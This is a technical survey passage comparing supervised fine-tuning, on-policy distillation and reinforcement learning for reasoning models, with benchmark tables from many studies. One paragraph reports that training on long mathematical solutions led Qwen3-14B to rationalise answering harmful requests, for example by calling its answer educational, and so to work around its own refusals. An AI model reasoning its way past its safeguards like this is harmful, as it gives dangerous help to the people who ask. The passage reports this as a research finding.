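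Alibaba's Qwen team combines both kinds of distillation, starting with SFT on the teachers' answers and then using on-policy distillation. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), distillation gave the team's small models better pass@1 and pass@64 than the four-stage training used for its largest models would have, with a tenth of the GPU hours. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two steps for vision-language models.

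*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a direct comparison by the Qwen team, in which RL raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. Both runs started from a model that had already learned from the teachers' answers, so the comparison covers only the second step of training.

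Sang and colleagues measured what each step contributes. With their RL-trained 8-billion-parameter teacher, the student scored 76.0% on MATH-500 after SFT on the teacher's answers alone, 77.6% after on-policy distillation alone, and 79.3% after SFT followed by distillation. They argue that an untrained student rarely writes what the teacher would write, so the teacher's scores on the student's answers are extreme and noisy, and that imitating the teacher first makes the student's answers more like the teacher's.

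### What small students fail to pick up

On-policy distillation shares some of RL's dependence on the base model because the student writes the answers. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) measured this by distilling Qwen3-8B into students with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters. In the simpler of its two settings, the models answer without a separate reasoning phase. The table gives averages over AIME 2026, the easier competition set AMC23, and 200 problems from GSM8K. The last two columns count a problem as solved if any of 32 or 48 attempts succeeded.

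| Student | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | Many attempts, before | Many attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 42.7% | 54.9% | 73.6% | 79.1% |
| 1.7B | 29.4% | 44.0% | 64.6% | 72.5% |
| 0.6B | 4.8% | 32.8% | 51.2% | 59.3% |

In all 27 combinations of student, benchmark and training route, the distilled student's single-attempt accuracy stayed below the accuracy it could reach in many attempts before distillation. This is a loose ceiling, because 48 attempts will usually include a success on any problem the student solves more than a few per cent of the time. Stronger evidence is that problems the student had never solved supplied at most an eighth of the gain. Most of the improvement was therefore sharpening, as in RL: the student became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. The one clear exception was on AIME 2026, a hard benchmark, where the share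 of problems the 4-billion-parameter student could solve in many attempts rose from 40% to 70% with a reasoning phase.

SFT trains the student on unfamiliar solutions, while on-policy distillation mostly depends on the student generating them first. This is a good reason to begin with SFT when the student's coverage is poor.

The reasoning phase brought a second problem. A model that reasons at length has to write a marker to end its reasoning before it answers, and early in training the students largely stopped writing it. Among the 0.6-billion-parameter student's training answers, the share that ended their reasoning fell from 58% in the first five steps to 11% in the next five. The teacher's scores usually supported ending the reasoning where a student did so. But in a typical answer that ran to the length limit, the teacher's probability of stopping never exceeded about one in ten million,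 so its scores did not push the student to stop.

Distillation kept the stops that came after a correct answer and removed most of the others. Before training, 52% of the largest student's stops came after a correct answer, compared with 4% of the smallest student's, so the smallest student had almost no stops for distillation to keep. Many of the smallest student's unfinished answers contained the correct value early on, but the student kept writing.

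On-policy distillation is also weak at teaching facts. In the synthetic tests of *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), students learning a procedure went from near zero to above 95% correct in all four models, but they never got beyond about 30% when the answers depended on facts that only the teacher knew. The teacher's low score on a wrong digit shows that the digit is wrong but doesn't supply the right one. A developer who wants a small model to know new facts has to put them in the training text.

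### Whether the teacher's training belongs in the bill

Comparisons that favour distillation usually leave out the cost of training the teacher. DeepSeek spent 147,000 GPU hours, or about $294,000 at its assumed rental price, turning its base model into R1. That total includes 5,000 hours for creating the SFT data. Charging all of it to one 32-billion-parameter student would overstate the cost of distillation, because DeepSeek wanted R1 anyway and made six students from it. DeepSeek also published the weights, so other developers could use the teacher without paying for its training.

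The Qwen team's on-policy distillation used about 16,100 fewer GPU hours than RL. If a developer trained a teacher only for distillation, and that training took as many GPU hours as R1's, it would need about nine such students to save as much compute as the teacher used. This rough estimate ignores differences in hardware and the students' higher accuracy. It makes sense to count the teacher's training as part of distillation's compute if the developer would not otherwise have done it.

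On-policy distillation doesn't always take less computation than RL, even when the teacher's training isn't counted. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, compared the two for equal amounts of computation. They estimate that GRPO uses about $10N_s$ arithmetic operations per generated token, where $N_s$ is the number of parameters in the student. On-policy distillation adds $2N_t$ for a teacher with $N_t$ parameters. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, that is 81 billion operations per token instead of 17 billion, so the student has to learn almost five times as much from each token for distillation to match GRPO with the same computation.

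In a November 2026 study, GRPO did better than distillation from ready-made Qwen3 teachers of up to 32 billion parameters in nearly every setting. On programming problems, a 4-billion-parameter student reached 46.4% with GRPO after 0.6 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ operations), while distillation from an 8-billion-parameter teacher peaked at 36.7% after 45.7 exaFLOPs. The distilled students' answers also grew until they hit the length limit, which increased the computation needed for each step and resembles the stopping problem above. Distillation did better with one attempt per prompt instead of eight, but only when the training data were all mathematics.

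GRPO did better even on problems that the teacher usually solved but the student had failed in all 32 test attempts. RL may still need some initial successes, because 32 failures rule out only success rates above about 9%, and RL can learn from much lower rates. The result shows that RL can work well on problems that look hopeless in a small test, but it doesn't show what happens when the success rate really is one in a million.

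These findings are hard to reconcile with the Qwen team's tenfold saving. Liu and colleagues tried starting from a student already trained on reasoning data, as the Qwen team did, but the methods ranked in the same order. The choice of teacher made a much bigger difference. When the teacher was a copy of the student already trained with GRPO, distillation matched the teacher's mathematics accuracy with a fiftieth of the computation GRPO had needed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports similar figures, with 7 to 10 times fewer steps and 50 to 100 times less computation than GRPO.

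The fiftyfold saving doesn't help when there is only one teacher. The developer already has the GRPO-trained model, and distilling it back into the original student brings the total computation to 102% of what GRPO used. The saving becomes useful with several teachers. Liu and colleagues trained one copy of a model on mathematics and another on programming, then distilled both into a single student, with each teacher scoring the prompts from its own subject. Distillation added 5.2% to the computation used to train the two specialists. The student matched a model trained by GRPO on both subjects at once, and the whole process took 42% less computation.

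### Why the strongest model needs something else

Once the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher, the reverse KL divergence is zero and the student has nothing left to learn from distillation. A student can still outperform its teacher. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model finished 11 points above its teacher, a GRPO-trained copy of the same model, which surprised the researchers. But the method isn't designed to produce this result, and small students more often finish well below their teachers. In *Solving Without Stopping*, the 0.6-billion-parameter student reached about a third of its teacher's single-attempt accuracy when both reasoned at length.

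A developer whose model is already the best available has no better one to copy. DeepSeek concludes from its own comparison that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human ability may still take stronger base models and larger-scale RL. R1-Zero, which was trained with RL and no SFT, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model reached 72.6% only because RL had first produced its teacher.

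Developers of the largest models now also use distillation to combine the abilities of several models. Liu and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 train separate experts in different subjects and then distil them into one model. That model can be better overall than any one of its teachers, because no single expert is good at everything. Each expert still has to get its ability from something other than a stronger model, and in Liu and colleagues' version of the method it gets it from RL.

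## Supervised training and hints that prepare a model for reinforcement learning

SFT can make a correct answer common enough for RL to find, and RL can then make it reliable. In the two-answer model, raising the success rate from 0.1% to 10% with SFT takes about 4.8 units of training time, and raising it from there to 50% with RL takes 13.3 more. Going from 0.1% to 50% with RL alone takes 1,013 units. SFT alone would take 7.9, but it is faster only because the calculation assumes perfect target answers. Real SFT tends to level off on a fixed set of solutions, and it gives a model no practice at continuing from its own mistakes.

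Jiang and colleagues suggest that SFT usually comes first where good expert answers exist, because it is simpler and more stable. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, SFT on 9 million examples precedes seven later stages and "sets the floor RL builds on". The two methods can also complement each other outside mathematics and programming. *Dissecting Post-Training*, which trains models to convert documents into formatted text, reports that SFT was better at teaching layout, while RL was better at getting the text, tables and formulas right.

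### Separate stages or a mixture

Since RL learns nothing from a group of failed attempts, many researchers have tried adding expert solutions during RL instead of before it. These mixed methods differ in how they do so:

- LUFFY puts a stronger model's solutions into the groups alongside the model's own attempts.
- ReLIFT alternates RL with SFT on problems the model has failed.
- HPT uses SFT on a problem if every attempt fails and GRPO otherwise.
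- SRFT combines both losses in every batch.
- Prefix-RFT gives the model the start of an expert solution and lets it continue.

Papers on these methods reported better results than SFT followed by RL. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of that advantage to software bugs that had weakened the SFT baselines. To save memory, training software splits each batch into small pieces and adds up their gradients. In some configurations of DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, only the gradient from the first piece reached the optimiser. With eight pieces per batch, seven-eighths of the data would have had no effect. A smaller bug in other software gave too much weight to pieces with few tokens. Fixing both bugs raised the average score after SFT from 48.3% to 54.0%.

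The ranking reversed once SFT was working properly. All the methods in the table used the same 46,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen and five for Llama.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2% | 33.9% |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0% | 43.7% |
| SRFT | 53.2% | 16.2% |
| HPT | 52.7% | 21.5% |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8% | 17.0% |

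The gap is much wider on Llama, which saw less mathematics in pretraining. After SFT, Llama earned the reward in about 60% of its attempts at the start of RL. With LUFFY and ReLIFT, it started near zero and never exceeded 30% in 500 steps. Both methods gave it expert solutions to learn from, but they used most of their computation on failed attempts.

The separate stages can also use less computation. A version with 50 RL steps instead of 500, at a higher learning rate, still averaged 55.6% on Qwen. It used $3.6\times10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, compared with $6.7\times10^{19}$ for LUFFY and $8.8\times10^{19}$ for ReLIFT.

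The Llama comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the table takes the three mixed methods' scores from their original papers, which used a simpler prompt. A mixed method might still help a model that has already had proper SFT, but Limozin and colleagues did not test this.

### Why the best SFT score can mislead

When a developer has several fine-tuned versions of a model, choosing the most accurate one for RL can be a mistake. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) found many cases of this in tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters, which used more than a million GPU hours.

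In one comparison, Llama3-8B models trained on varied, unrepeated examples scored 5% lower on MATH-500 after SFT than models trained several times on fewer examples. After RL, the models trained on varied examples scored 5.9% higher. Training on the shortest solutions had a similar effect to repeating examples, with quick gains from SFT but a lower final score. SFT raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy substantially, but in some runs the model ended RL less accurate than it did when RL started directly from the base model, without SFT.

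In most of the experiments, two passes of SFT over half the examples beat one pass over all of them, both before and after RL. With longer training, eight passes gave higher accuracy than two after SFT but lower accuracy after RL. A likely reason is that a model can raise its accuracy during SFT by becoming more certain of solutions it already finds, so its SFT score includes a gain that RL would have produced anyway.

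Kang and colleagues looked for better predictors of the result of RL. Their two predictors are pass@64 and the loss on held-out reasoning examples, which rises when a model starts to memorise its training data. The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and accuracy after RL, where 1 means the predictor ranks the models perfectly.

| What varied in SFT | Model | Accuracy | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
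|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The last two rows omit held-out loss because it can only be compared between models trained on the same kind of data. A model trained on short solutions will have a high loss on long ones whether or not it has memorised anything.

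These correlations are high, but each was calculated from only 10 to 17 fine-tuned models, all trained on mathematics with GRPO. The table also leaves out Qwen3, whose versions performed too similarly after RL to rank. Still, sampling each candidate a few hundred times per problem takes far less computation than running RL on all of them, since each RL run here took up to five days.

### What too much supervised training does

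Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, tested the effects of extreme repetition by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model, EvoLM-4B, for either 2 or 32 passes over the same mathematics data. The longer training cut the model's average entropy per token from 0.184 to 0.024, so at most points in an answer it gave nearly all the probability to a single next token. They then ran the same GRPO training on both versions and measured average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

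| Starting point | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 10.8% | 20.0% |
| 32 passes | 11.8% | 17.5% |
| 32 passes, then repair | 8.1% | 19.7% |

The problem is described as a loss of plasticity, meaning that further training can no longer change the model effectively. During RL, the overtrained model had larger gradients than the other model, but its parameters moved less. This is possible because the optimiser scales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so large gradients that keep changing direction largely cancel out. Lost coverage may also explain part of the result. A model that is nearly certain of every token writes similar answers each time, so a group of its answers tends to be all correct or all wrong.

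The repair happens before RL and needs no retraining. It begins by averaging the parameters of the overtrained model with those of the base model:

$$\theta=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{SFT}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the averaging undoes half of every change that SFT made. The method then resets the small share of neurons that contribute most to the overconfident predictions to their base-model values. The averaging alone brought accuracy after RL to 19.3%, so it accounts for most of the recovery. The repaired model had the lowest score of the three before RL, so a developer choosing by accuracy at that stage would have rejected it.

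Few developers would make 32 passes over their data. The harm was also less clear in a second experiment, where Qwen3-8B learned to handle customer service requests. After RL, the overtrained version did worse on retail tasks (70.3% against 78.3%) but better on airline tasks (19.9% against 16.1%).

Larger models may tolerate more training before this happens. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) studied long pretraining runs and found that increasing model size delayed the loss of plasticity, with diminishing returns, but did not prevent it. If the same is true of SFT, small models need more care at this stage, and the rule of thumb is to give them the most SFT.

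### Supervised training that protects coverage

*TailSFT*, an August 2026 method by Malladi and colleagues, tries to avoid the problem during SFT. Ordinary SFT keeps raising the probability of every target answer, including those the model already produces easily. The extra probability has to come from other answers, some of which may be correct. *TailSFT* stops training on an answer for the time being once the model has learned it well enough, in three steps:

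1. Before training, it records the model's average loss per token on every target answer.
2. For each batch, it measures how far each of these losses has fallen.
3. It leaves out a set fraction of the batch, the answers whose loss has fallen most, and trains on the others.

Suppose a batch has four answers whose losses have changed from 1.2 to 0.5, 0.3 to 0.25, 2.0 to 1.9, and 0.9 to 0.7. If *TailSFT* is set to skip a quarter of the answers, it skips the first, whose loss has fallen the most. A simpler rule that skips the answer with the lowest current loss would drop the second, though its loss has fallen by only 0.05. Malladi and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that comparing with the starting loss can always give coverage at least as good as ordinary SFT or a fixed loss threshold.

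They fine-tuned OLMo-3 7B on several datasets and tested it on 18 combinations of dataset and benchmark. Compared with ordinary SFT, *TailSFT* raised pass@16 in 15 of them, by up to 16.8 percentage points, while changes in pass@1 were mixed. They then ran GRPO from both kinds of starting point. On the programming benchmark MBPP+, the order reversed for all three datasets:

| SFT data | Method | pass@1 before RL | pass@16 before RL | pass@1 after RL |
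|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode | Ordinary SFT | 53.0% | 74.7% | 69.6% |
| BigCode | TailSFT | 51.4% | 78.8% | 73.5% |
| Magicoder | Ordinary SFT | 55.4% | 75.3% | 70.5% |
| Magicoder | TailSFT | 54.6% | 78.7% | 73.2% |
| OpenCodeInstruct | Ordinary SFT | 58.3% | 81.2% | 74.7% |
| OpenCodeInstruct | TailSFT | 55.8% | 82.4% | 76.3% |

In every row, accuracy after RL is a few points below pass@16 before RL. We would expect this if RL mostly trains the model to solve problems in one attempt that it could already solve within 16.

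A developer can check whether *TailSFT* is likely to help by doing one ordinary SFT run. For each problem that the base model solves sometimes but not always, the developer uses the success rates before and after SFT to estimate the change in pass@16. For example, if the base model solves two problems 10% of the time each, and SFT raises one to 30% and lowers the other to 2%, average accuracy rises from 10% to 16%. But estimated pass@16 rises by only 18 points on the first problem, from 81% to almost 100%, and falls by 54 points on the second. In the 11 combinations where such losses outweighed the gains, *TailSFT* improved coverage in ten and left it about the same in one.

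### Dividing problems between the stages

Developers can also choose which problems to use for SFT and which to keep for RL. In *Learning What to Learn*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for two very small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Llama3.2-1B-Instruct. They sampled 64 answers to each GSM8K training problem and sorted the problems by success rate. SFT used problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, followed by harder ones. RL used only problems that the model solved at least once after SFT. When every attempt at a problem failed, a stronger model corrected the first mistake in one of the attempts and wrote a short new solution. The correction and the new solution were then used in another round of SFT.

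Hard problems helped when they came after the medium ones, and helped more when their solutions were rewritten. A stronger model's original solutions often skipped steps or were too long for such small models to follow. The researchers had each step scored for how much the solution depended on it and how abruptly it followed from the last, and measured how unlikely it was under the small model. They used these results to decide which steps to expand, shorten or remove. After two rounds of SFT and RL, Qwen averaged 49.7% on five benchmarks with the rewritten solutions and 44.0% with the originals. Llama averaged 48.5% and 40.2%. GRPO alone reached 44.1% for Qwen and 39.2% for Llama, though it did not use a stronger model.

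In a separate test, running RL without the problems that had no successes raised the average by about two points for both models, probably because more informative problems took their place in each batch.

*DeReason* (2026) divides the data in the opposite way, using easier problems for SFT and harder ones for RL. The two approaches conflict less than they seem to because they measure difficulty differently. He and colleagues use the model's own success rate, while *DeReason* has a language model rate each problem from 1 to 5 and uses those rated 4 or 5 for RL. A capable model may solve a problem rated 4 in a third of its attempts, which would make the problem suitable for RL under either scheme. A half-billion-parameter model may be unable to solve the same problem, so a rating that doesn't depend on the model being trained is riskier for small models.

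### Hints for problems the model never solves

A hint can make a problem solvable during RL by giving the model part of the solution. Suppose a solution has twelve steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It solves the problem about once in 4,096 attempts, so only 0.2% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. If the prompt includes the first nine steps, the success rate rises to 12.5%, and 66% of groups contain both successes and failures.

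*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) trains models with RL first on a broad set of problems and then on hard ones, with partial solutions in the prompt as hints.

After training with the hint, the model may still rarely succeed without it. In the example, suppose RL raises the success rate on each of the last three steps to 95% but leaves the first nine unchanged. Without the hint, the model then succeeds about once in 600 attempts, seven times as often as before. It has to practise the earlier steps too, for instance with hints that become shorter as it improves.

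Some evidence suggests that supplied steps carry over poorly. *Beyond Accuracy* also reports that RL may improve models' ability to carry out a plan they are given less than their ability to form and follow their own. Prefix-RFT, which trains on continuations of expert solutions, averaged 17.0% on Llama in the comparison above, half what plain SFT achieved with the complete solutions.

The boundary-aware method in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) puts its guidance into a short SFT stage, so the model never sees hints during RL. Each round has three steps:

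1. **Find the boundary.** The model makes up to 256 attempts at each training problem, in three separate runs. The average number of attempts before the first success places the problem in one of five bands: easy (1), medium (2 to 8), hard (9 to 32), frontier (33 to 256) or beyond (no success in 256).
2. **Guide a few problems.** A stronger model writes structured solutions to 20 problems, ten from the easier end of the frontier band and ten that lie just beyond it. The model trains on these solutions with SFT.
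3. **Run RL.** The developers choose a range of bands that is as hard as possible while still including enough problems the model sometimes solves, and run ordinary GRPO on it.

The next round starts with new measurements, since some problems will have moved to an easier band. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points above the base models, while plain RL left it 0.5 points below. The base models had failed all 256 attempts at 538 test problems. The trained models solved 226 of these and failed 38 that the base models had solved, a larger imbalance than chance alone would produce.

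It is less clear that the models learned new mathematics. Some of their starting scores are far too low to reflect their ability. One model, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, solved only 15.2% of MATH500 with one attempt per problem, although DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model scored 83.9% on that benchmark. The larger model probably ran out of tokens or gave its answers in the wrong format. A few examples of complete, well-organised solutions could fix such problems and raise both pass@1 and pass@256.

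The benefits were also uneven. With one attempt per problem on MATH500, Qwen3-8B scored higher after plain RL (46.2% compared with 34.4%). Llama-3.1-8B's pass@256 rose from 73.6% to 88.0% on MATH500 but stayed at 20.0% on the harder AIME 2025, where the model still solved nothing with one attempt.

### When RL after SFT adds nothing

RL can also fail on a model that succeeds often. Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to operate simple web pages by clicking, typing and selecting. After SFT, it completed 27 of 55 test episodes (49.1%). They then tried GRPO with 18 different settings. The best two runs each completed two more episodes than the SFT model, which could easily be chance. Raising the learning rate cut the success rate to about a third and then to zero.

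The explanation is that they tested the model with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most likely next token, while RL learns from random samples. Suppose that on one page the model gives the right action a probability of 60% and a wrong one 40%. Greedy decoding always picks the right action, so RL can make the samples more reliable but cannot improve the test score. If the probabilities are 30% and 70%, greedy decoding always fails, but the samples still succeed 30% of the time. RL can reinforce those successes until the right action becomes the most likely one.

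Gan and colleagues therefore define headroom as the success rate of sampled attempts minus the success rate of greedy decoding. When they applied the same training recipe to tasks with positive headroom, the success rate rose by 22 points. A developer can measure headroom before RL by testing the fine-tuned model with both sampling and greedy decoding. If greedy decoding does better, RL is unlikely to improve a product that uses it, though RL may still help a product that samples its answers.

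With 55 episodes, the main result cannot rule out a gain of several points. Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?*, an August 2026 study of structured output that controlled for difficulty, concluded that room for improvement ("headroom") is not enough on its own for RL to help.

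## Effects on tasks outside the training data

Training a model on one task changes how well it does on others. Transfer is an improvement on a task absent from the training data, as when training on mathematics makes a model better at programming. Forgetting is the loss of an ability the model had before training. For example, SFT on a larger model's answers made Command R7B better at following instructions but lowered its mathematics score by about four points.

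A model that forgets loses abilities it had before training, rather than merely failing to improve on untrained tasks. A test score on an untrained task shows only the net change, so a model that reasons better can still score lower if it no longer answers in the required format. The starting model also matters, because an instruction-tuned model has more learned behaviors to lose than one that has only been pretrained.

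### The claim that SFT memorizes and RL generalizes

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) began the debate, using two tasks whose rules could change between training and testing. In the first, a card game, the model has to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt always states the rule. With a king, a six and two fours, 10 + 6 + 4 + 4 makes 24 under the training rule. Under the test rule, that sum is 27, and a correct answer is 4 × (13 − 6) − 4. In the second task, the model follows directions through a city, answering with compass directions in training and with "left" or "right" in the test.

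Chu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B initial SFT, then continued with either RL or more SFT, using the same amount of computation for each. The table gives results under the changed rules. The navigation scores are the share of individual steps that were correct.

| Task | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
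| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Much of this contrast comes from forgetting. The model could already navigate with "left" and "right", and SFT on compass directions almost destroyed that ability. RL did transfer, but its gains on the card game were only three to four points. They also depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the verifier. On the text version under the changed rule, RL added 6.0 points with ten rounds of feedback but 0.5 with one round.

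Every SFT example used the same rule, so a model could fit the data without reading the rule in the prompt. The RL prompts also used only one rule, so the lack of variety doesn't explain why RL did less damage.

### Why RL changes a model less

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes that RL forgets less than SFT because it stays closer to the starting model. Most tasks have many correct answers. RL reinforces correct answers that the model already gives, while SFT trains the model to give the answers developers supplied, even if it would rarely have given them before.

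The distance here is the KL divergence, where KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over answers sampled from P. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and the base model gives A 40% of the time and B 10%. The table compares three ways of raising its accuracy from 50% to 98%.

| | A | B | Wrong | KL(trained‖base) | KL(base‖trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
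| Both correct answers scaled up equally | 78.4% | 19.6% | 2% | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| Nearly all probability on A | 97% | 1% | 2% | 0.77 | 1.49 |
| Nearly all probability on B | 1% | 97% | 2% | 2.10 | 2.86 |

Scaling up the probabilities of both correct answers by the same factor gives the smallest divergence possible at this accuracy, whichever direction it is measured in. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient with rewards of 0 and 1 converges to the fully correct model closest to the starting one. In Cheng and colleagues' mathematical model, RL without a penalty for drifting instead concentrates on whichever correct strategies were most common at the start. The third row shows this outcome, which is still much closer to the base model than the fourth. SFT could produce the third or fourth row, depending on whether the target answers were A or B.

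Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use with both SFT and RL, trying dozens of settings for each method, and measured its scores on six unrelated benchmarks. Those scores barely changed as the model learned the new task with RL, but they fell substantially with SFT. When the model learned mathematics with SFT, even a small gain came with a sharp drop in the benchmark scores.

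They then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting. In a small image classifier, KL(base‖trained), measured only on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the parameters had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

The researchers also used the classifier to test the cause directly. Its task was to show whether a digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the same parity, so they could calculate which fully correct set of labels was closest to the base model. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. In a separate comparison on the chemistry questions, training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, while an off-policy method that also used wrong answers behaved like SFT. The benefit therefore comes from on-policy data, and rejection-sampling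 fine-tuning should have the same benefit when the samples are fresh.

This is good evidence for models of up to 7 billion parameters, but Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why a large shift on one task damages performance on others.

### When SFT transfers

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies often stopped SFT too soon. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long, verified solutions generated by Qwen3-32B. After one pass over the data, the model was much better at mathematics but had gained little on some other reasoning tests and had become worse at following instructions. This is the usual result, but over eight passes, several scores on tests outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and ended above the base model's.

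The model's answers became very long during the dip and then shortened. Early in training, it often explored one unproductive path after another, as if it had learned to write long answers before learning to use the extra length to solve problems.

Repeating a small set of examples helped more than training once on a larger set. With the same number of updates and the same batch size, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%. Eight passes may be too many for a developer who plans to run RL afterwards, however, because Kang and colleagues found that they led to lower accuracy after RL than two passes did.

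The quality of the solutions made an even bigger difference. The table shows Qwen3-14B-Base after eight passes over different data.

| Training data | MATH500 | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Long solutions by Qwen3-32B | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same, final write-up only | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
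| Human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Long solutions to Countdown puzzles | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Someone who had tested SFT with only the human solutions would have concluded that it does not generalize. The Countdown result is the most surprising because the puzzle requires only basic arithmetic. The model probably carried over the habit of trying an approach, checking it and backtracking.

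Weaker models benefited less from the same long solutions. The 8- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models improved less, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every test, including mathematics, and was still writing long answers at the end of training. Size alone does not explain these differences, because InternLM2.5-20B is larger than Qwen3-14B but started at 53.7% on MATH500, and the Countdown data raised its score by less than one point, compared with almost 14 points for Qwen3-14B.

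Training on the long solutions also made models more likely to answer harmful requests, although the training data contained only mathematics. After this training, 67% of Qwen3-14B's responses to such requests included reasoning that justified answering instead of refusing, for instance by calling the answer educational. The figure was 31% after training on the final write-ups alone and 6% for the base model. The persistence that helps a model solve hard problems may also lead it to work around its own refusals.

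Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same problems with the same number of updates. SFT did better than GRPO on all five reasoning benchmarks, and results on the other benchmarks were mixed. However, SFT had the advantage of a strong teacher, and the two runs used different amounts of computation.

### The source and amount of SFT data

Comparisons of SFT and RL often use the same problems but very different numbers of answers per problem. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve tasks from other subjects. RL, which sampled eight answers per problem, raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem scored lower than RL, whether the answers came from the stronger Qwen3-14B or from the RL-trained Qwen2.5-7B. Answers from the RL-trained model transferred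 better than those from Qwen3-14B, and a mixture with 70% from the RL-trained model was better than either.

Hou and colleagues then increased the amount of SFT data. With as many correct answers as RL had sampled, about 39,000, SFT came close to RL outside mathematics. When they added about 98,000 incorrect answers, to match the total number RL had sampled, SFT matched RL. With 90% of the answers from the RL-trained copy and 10% from Qwen3-14B, SFT did better than RL. But on Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture only tied with RL, scoring 42.6 against RL's 42.5.

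More data helped partly because larger datasets contained more of the rarer ways to solve a problem, which the trained models then used in other subjects. Leaving out problems that RL had never solved also improved transfer, even though it shrank the dataset from about 15,000 answers to 10,000. RL makes this selection automatically, since a group of attempts with no successes produces no update. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies vision-language models, also proposes filtering SFT data to narrow the gap with RL.

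These results show that SFT can transfer as well as RL, but not that it can replace RL, because at least half the answers in the best mixtures came from a model already trained with RL. Those answers probably work well because they are close to what the base model would write, as the KL account predicts.

Some of the measured transfer may come from changes in answer format. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so random guessing scores about 10%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% before training, 45.7% after RL and 1.1% after SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem. A model that scores far below chance is probably giving answers in a format that the grader cannot parse.

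### RL also forgets

Cheng and colleagues, whose coverage results appeared earlier, also measured forgetting. They tested their mathematics-trained Qwen and Gemma models on 14 tasks from other areas, comparing GRPO with SFT on 40,000 solutions generated by Qwen3-32B. Five of the 14 tasks are shown here.

| Test | Qwen: before | Qwen: RL | Qwen: SFT | Gemma: before | Gemma: RL | Gemma: SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
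| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3% | 66.1% | 61.8% | 69.3% | 65.0% | 49.6% |
| Sense of time (MC-TACO) | 50.0% | 63.5% | 66.7% | 76.5% | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| Tool use | 30.9% | 22.7% | 4.1% | 43.3% | 52.6% | 9.3% |
| Instructions (IFEval) | 66.2% | 59.6% | 22.0% | 69.3% | 68.1% | 23.9% |
| Spotting false statements (HaluEval) | 35.8% | 29.1% | 0.0% | 61.2% | 60.2% | 0.0% |

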